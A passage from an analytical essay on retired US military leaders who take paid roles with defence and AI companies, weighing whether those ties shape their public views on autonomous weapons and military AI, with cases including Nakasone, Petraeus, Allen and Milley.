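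Some reformers want stricter rules. A bill from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim would keep former top officials out of big defence companies for four years, as Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. Hartung and Fisher would bar four-star officers from any firm that receives $1 billion or more a year in Pentagon contracts. Neither proposal would do much to keep them out of AI start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a Pentagon agreement in 2025 worth up to $200 million, far below that threshold, and most four-star officers now choose smaller firms, according to Hartung and Fisher's figures.

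### What a paid role can and can't prove

Critics have found officers who backed a product while serving and then joined the company that made it. General James Cartwright, as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, stopped the Army from cancelling a surveillance balloon in 2010. After he retired, he joined the board of Raytheon, which made the balloon. While Jim Mattis commanded US forces in the Middle East, he pressed the Army to use blood tests from the start-up Theranos. He later joined its board for $150,000 a year and defended the company. The tests didn't work, and prosecutors charged the founder with fraud.

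Mattis also testified that he had put $85,000 of his own money into Theranos, so he probably believed in the product. A sincere general who can't judge the technology can therefore mislead people as badly as one who only wants the money, and AI is harder to judge than a blood test.

Marybeth Peterson Ulrich, a retired Air Force colonel, objects on ethical grounds in *"Cashing In" Stars*. She worries most about officers who are paid by a defence firm, a media outlet and the government at the same time. She asks whether retired officers who exploit their service for private interests should still count as full members of the military profession.

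The argument for these jobs is that former officials bring real expertise. GAO found that contractors gain knowledge and skills from them, and that the Pentagon communicates better with its suppliers as a result. For example, an engineer who has never stood watch on a ship may not know that the crew will have four seconds to approve a shot, and a retired admiral can tell her before she designs the screen.

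Hartung and Fisher replied that this can't be the main purpose of the hiring, because a study by Warren's office found that over 90 percent of senior officials who join the industry become lobbyists. Their own figures don't support that reply for four-star officers, since only five of 26 did lobbying work. Directors can use their contacts too, but the 90 percent figure is weak evidence of why companies want directors.

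A subtler objection is that hiring retired officers can skew public debate even if everyone is honest. In a hypothetical group of 100 retired officers, half want firm limits on autonomous weapons and half want faster adoption. Companies hire 30 of those who want faster adoption, and the jobs bring conference invitations, so those 30 speak in public three times as often as everyone else. Supporters of faster adoption then make 110 appearances for every 50 by supporters of limits, or about 69 percent of the total, although nobody has changed their mind. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quoted Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center as saying that leading AI companies had become influential by "framing too much regulation as a national security liability". A retired general who works for one of these companies and sincerely agrees would help to spread that message.

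Three kinds of evidence help in judging a former leader's view, and they are usually more useful than asking whether a company paid for it. A statement that could cost the speaker's employer money deserves extra weight, though an employer's interests are often more complicated than they look. Disclosure lets listeners decide how far to discount an opinion, as when Lord Houghton listed his company roles before asking the House of Lords for less caution. If someone held a view before taking the job, the job probably didn't create it. This evidence is weaker for officers who expect to join the industry, since they may start to favour a future employer while still in uniform.

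### Paul Nakasone and OpenAI

Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, directed the NSA and US Cyber Command until February 2024. OpenAI appointed him to its board that June. On March 2, 2026, three days after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic, Nakasone told a conference in California that Anthropic was "not a supply chain risk" and that the decision was "just not right", according to Axios' *Not a supply chain risk*.

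OpenAI had just agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems and stood to win business that Anthropic lost, but like every AI supplier, it had reason to fear that it might be next. It had publicly opposed the designation, as Nakasone did. He warned that singling out one company could undo decades of work to build trust in Silicon Valley. OpenAI did not need him to speak, since a director can easily say nothing about a rival's troubles.

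He does well on the other tests. Axios mentioned his board seat in its headline. He also believed in working with technology companies before he took the job, since he had set up an AI security centre at the NSA in 2023 to work with industry.

Nakasone defended Anthropic's place as a supplier, which is different from defending its two limits. On mass surveillance, he said that government powers must follow the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and presidential orders, and he wanted lawmakers to think harder about how to monitor the military's use of AI. His answer relied mostly on existing law, which is closer to the Pentagon's position than to Anthropic's. He also asked Americans to trust the intelligence agencies. His forty years in uniform could explain that view at least as well as his seat on OpenAI's board.

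His remarks changed nothing that anyone can see. Hegseth signed the designation the next day.

### Advisers and the terms for military use

Directors such as Nakasone vote on company decisions and owe the company legal duties. Members of an advisory council usually do neither, and companies seldom publish members' advice or pay. If former leaders were influencing what AI companies let armed forces do, they would most likely do so through these boards and councils, but there is little evidence that they have.

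OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, five months before Nakasone joined its board, so he can't have caused that change as a director. Later that year, OpenAI and Anduril agreed to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's data on hostile drones. Nakasone was on the board by then, but there is no public record of what he said about the deal. OpenAI may have already decided to work with the military and wanted a director who knew it well.

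Anthropic set up a council on national security and the public sector in August 2025. An unsigned Chinese e-book on the website yangbenwai names two members, though its list deserves some caution. Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive, was acting secretary of defense in 2019 and should not be confused with Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general. Dave Luber is a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Neither was a general or admiral. The book also says that Rob Joyce, who held the NSA post before Luber, became an adviser to OpenAI. It attributes these appointments to each company recruiting separately, not to coordination.

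Anthropic's two limits were in its Pentagon terms well before August 2025, so the council can't have invented them. The council could have influenced the company's decision that autumn to drop most of its other restrictions, since former Pentagon officials would have been obvious people to ask which ones the military found least acceptable. But Anthropic hasn't said whether it asked them. The advisers' contacts didn't prevent the company from being blacklisted six months after the council began.

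### David Petraeus and the 2030 forecast

David Petraeus is a retired Army general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan and then ran the CIA. He joined the private equity firm KKR in 2013 and also invests his own money in start-ups. KKR has owned defence businesses, including the German sensor maker Hensoldt.

In October 2026 he predicted that by 2030 armed forces would have "autonomous systems of autonomous systems", according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026). He described sensors that pass data to a central command system, which directs weapons with little or no human involvement. AI staff officers would help run the operation and "never sleep, never eat, never take a break". He said that the United States had not yet made some of the institutional changes this would require, and that Britain could take the lead.

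The forecast suits an investor, because people who expect autonomous warfare by 2030 have a reason to invest in it now. TechSpot described Petraeus only as a retired general and former CIA director, so its readers couldn't take his work in finance into account. Petraeus may not have been responsible for that omission. It is hard to test whether his views changed when he moved into finance, because he left government in 2012, before most of this technology existed.

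The strongest point in his favour is that he gave dates, so his predictions can be checked, unlike a general's vague claim that AI will transform war. He also expected Ukraine to use more autonomous systems by the end of 2026, so people can start checking soon. The Pentagon's plan for a command devoted to autonomous warfare suggests that he is right about the direction of change.

A forecast can also influence policy without recommending one. If officials come to believe that networks with almost no human involvement are inevitable, they will see a rule requiring a person to approve each target as a commitment to lose. The forecast does not necessarily contradict Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision to shoot, since Cooper was describing the present. But it is unclear from the account of the forecast which decisions Petraeus would keep for people.

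### John Allen and "hyperwar"

John Allen, the retired Marine general who led the American side of the Brookings and Tsinghua talks, helped to popularise the word "hyperwar". He and Amir Husain used it in *On Hyperwar*, a 2017 article in the US Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*, to mean fighting so fast that people play almost no part in the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Husain was the founder and chief executive of SparkCognition, a Texas AI company, and Allen sat on its board.

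The two men argued that a side which lets machines decide would overwhelm a side that waits for people, so the United States had to move quickly. This argument is very useful to companies that sell AI. That doesn't make it wrong, but it suits missile defence better than an attack on a truck in a town, where a commander often has a minute to look.

Allen's disclosure was better than many. His 2018 Brookings paper on AI and national security included a note that he was a SparkCognition director and that the company worked in fields the paper discussed. Since he had said little in public about AI before he began working with Husain, it's hard to know what he would have thought without the tie.

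His company role didn't stop him from supporting restraint. In 2020, in his paired essays with Fu Ying, he supported human oversight of AI weapons and talks with China about limits. That position fits poorly with the 2017 article, because overseeing each attack would be a handicap in hyperwar as he described it. It also does little to help anyone sell AI weapons on their speed. He may have thought that people could exercise control earlier, when they set a weapon's targets and boundaries, which is roughly how the Pentagon's directive works.

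### Mark Milley and Eric Schmidt

Mark Milley, a retired Army general, was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until the end of September 2023, two months after the period covered by Hartung and Fisher's count. In August 2024 he and Eric Schmidt published *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* in Foreign Affairs. They expected autonomous weapons and powerful algorithms to dominate future wars, and wanted the Pentagon to prepare by changing how it is organised and how it buys equipment.

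Schmidt had the more obvious conflict of interest. Besides his many AI investments, he had started a company to make military drones. Milley's known business tie was more distant. He had become a senior adviser to the bank JPMorgan Chase early in 2024, and a bank that size serves almost every industry. JPMorgan announced a large plan to finance companies important to national security, including defence and AI firms, but only in October 2025, more than a year after the article.

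Milley has the strongest record of consistency. In 2023, while chairman, he wrote in the military journal Joint Force Quarterly that robotics and AI were bringing the most fundamental change in the character of war in history. He said so repeatedly before the bank hired him or he wrote with Schmidt. His article with Schmidt also included warnings that would not help sell drones, such as that AI models tend to escalate in simulated wars.

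Milley's views were probably his own, but a former chairman's name made the article look like military advice, when his co-author, Schmidt, was in the business of selling drones. A reader who trusted Milley would have had to look up Schmidt's companies to know that.
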